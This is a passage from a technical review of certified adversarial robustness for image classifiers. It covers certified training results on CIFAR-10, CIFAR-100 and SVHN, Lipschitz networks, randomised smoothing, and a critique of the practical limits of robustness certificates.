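where 1 is a vector of ones. The sum of the final widths, times a coefficient, is added to the adversarial loss. This takes one pass through the network, while box bounds take about two.

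An 18-layer residual network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 lost its robustness to PGD about halfway through training at ε = 8/255, and by the third of 30 epochs at 24/255. All three methods prevented this at both radii. They also worked with N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the single step and, on its own, fails only at larger radii. At 24/255, they gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than training with five PGD steps, in less time. De Palma and colleagues had tuned the settings only for 24/255, and the same settings caused a large loss of robustness at 12/255.

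Results on other data were worse. On CIFAR-100, the methods prevented the collapse at 20/255 and above, but average robustness fell at radii below 24/255. On SVHN, N-FGSM never collapsed, ForwAbs helped slightly, and MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

Shallower networks and longer training helped on CIFAR-10. The table shows the seven-layer network's percentage accuracy under AutoAttack after 160 epochs, averaged over five runs.

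| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 | 4.31 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
| Box bounds only | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |

Box training beat ten-step PGD at 24/255 on CIFAR-10, and box bounds certified 16.56% of the images, almost as many as the network classified correctly under attack. At 16/255, box training's lead was within the uncertainty of the averages. These gains have limited practical value, because always predicting the same class would score 10%, and tuning for robustness at such radii greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, the radius most often used for comparisons, box training was more than ten points worse than PGD.

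Network depth may explain part of the pattern. Before training, the box loss of the 18-layer network was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower ones, so this loss could dominate training even with a tiny weight. De Palma and colleagues attribute the failures on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes, but did not test that explanation separately.

### How far deterministic certificates reach

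The largest standard benchmark for networks trained on relaxations is still the reduced ImageNet photographs, where certified accuracy is about 14%. Verifiers can check selected properties on larger inputs, as they did for VGG-16 in the 2026 contest, but these checks don't give a certified accuracy over a test set. Certificates based on limits to a network's sensitivity have been used on larger problems. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies them to ImageNet networks with one to two billion weights, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies them to networks that label every pixel.

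These sensitivity certificates are hard to apply to transformers because attention, the central operation in a transformer, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. As a result, no fixed limit on attention's rate of change holds for every possible input. The segmentation study excluded attention-based designs for this reason. A verifier can still bound attention within a small ball around one image, as α,β-CROWN did for the small vision transformers in the 2026 contest.

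Language models are much further from this kind of guarantee. The sentence classifiers in the same contest were tiny compared with a modern chatbot. Text also needs a different definition of a small change, because replacing a word does not shift every input number slightly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to certificates based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, but these cover models that classify sequences, not chatbots that generate open-ended text.

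### Built-in Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing

A function is Lipschitz with constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. SortNet's class scores have K = 1 for ℓ∞ changes, so its margins can shrink by at most 2ε. With a constant K for each class score, an image with margin m is safe at every ℓ∞ radius below m/(2K). With K = 1, a margin of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.05, more than 8/255. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) generalizes this to other norms. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains why the certificate is useless for most networks. Nearly all standard networks without attention have a finite K, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training, and multiplying the constants of the layers usually gives a number far larger than the true K. Ten layers with a constant of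 2 each give a bound of 1,024. Lipschitz networks avoid this by fixing the constant in the design, so, as with certified training, the network has to be built for the guarantee. LipNeXt, for example, uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve ℓ2 distances.

Randomised smoothing can certify an existing network of almost any design, but it changes the classifier that makes the predictions. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If that class has probability at least p under the noise, and every other class has probability at most q, the prediction is safe within the ℓ2 radius

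r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 give a radius of 0.64. The probabilities come from sampling, so the guarantee is itself probabilistic. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 predictions agree, p can be set no higher than about 0.9993 at that risk, which limits the radius to about 1.6. Covering the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. More noise extends the limit but makes images harder to classify. One remedy is to remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this on ImageNet with a pretrained classifier that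 has 88.6% ordinary accuracy. At larger radii, however, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that errors in estimating the noise distort the images and lower performance.

### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a deployed model secure, partly because nobody knows the correct labels for the inputs it receives. A certificate shows that the prediction is stable around the submitted input, but the prediction may be wrong, and the input may already be an adversarial example. Certified accuracy does not reflect this problem because researchers compute it on test images whose labels they know.

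The best reply is that distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker changes a clean image x by at most ε and submits x′. If the verifier certifies radius ε around x′, then x lies inside the certified ball and gets the same prediction. The attack therefore hasn't changed the prediction, and any error was there before it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker respects the limit. But a real attacker can exceed it and submit an image deep inside the wrong class, which may also be certified.

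They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing which regions contain no adversarial examples, so a search can skip them. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. The warning matters most for attackers who cannot compute the certificates themselves, since anyone with the weights can run a public verifier. In either case, a certificate only makes existing adversarial examples quicker to find.

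The shape of the certified region is a more serious limitation. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels by large amounts, so a small ℓ∞ ball does not contain the result. A certificate in one norm also gives only a weak guarantee in another. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees safety only within an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, about a sixteenth of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Conversely, an ℓ2 radius of 1 on an image with 150,528 colour values guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0026, or about 0.7/255.

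Cullen and colleagues' own theorem shows how much protection remains when an attacker switches norms, so they go too far when they write that switching can negate any certificate. A defender can also certify the changes that matter in a particular application. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, consider tasks such as malware detection, where attackers want harmful files to pass as harmless but have no reason to do the reverse. Their network's score for "malware" is a convex function of simple features of the file. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so the score and gradient at the current file limit how far a given change can lower the score. If the features are the inputs themselves, the certified ℓ∞ radius is the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A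 score of 2 and a sum of 40 give a radius of 0.05. The network gives certificates for every ℓp norm, but only for the "malware" class, and none covers a rewrite of the file that still works but has very different features.

Cullen and colleagues regard a missing certificate as the only reliable, actionable signal that current methods provide. A system could send uncertified inputs to a human reviewer or a slower check. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, the AD-CERT network has no certificate for a third of the images it classifies correctly, so refusing uncertified inputs would reject many correct predictions. An attacker could also cause refusals deliberately, because a certificate at an input x does not guarantee one at a perturbed input x′. With an exact verifier, certifying radius 2ε around x would guarantee a certificate of radius ε at every x′ within ε of x, but few images would pass at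 the larger radius.

Cullen and colleagues' remaining objections concern deployment. Certificates against altered inputs do not prevent an attacker from stealing the model or planting a backdoor during training. Research code is rarely ready for production, and results on MNIST or CIFAR-10 may not carry over to a company's own data. The verification contest compares speed and success under common rules but leaves out randomised smoothing and Lipschitz methods. They propose open, audited software modelled on OpenDP, a project that checks the code and proofs of privacy tools.

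They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and that current methods are meant for specialists who understand the limits. They agree that a certificate can improve security but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They cite no study of people misled by a robustness certificate. Their closest evidence is research on differential privacy, which found that people's expectations of privacy affect how they use a system.
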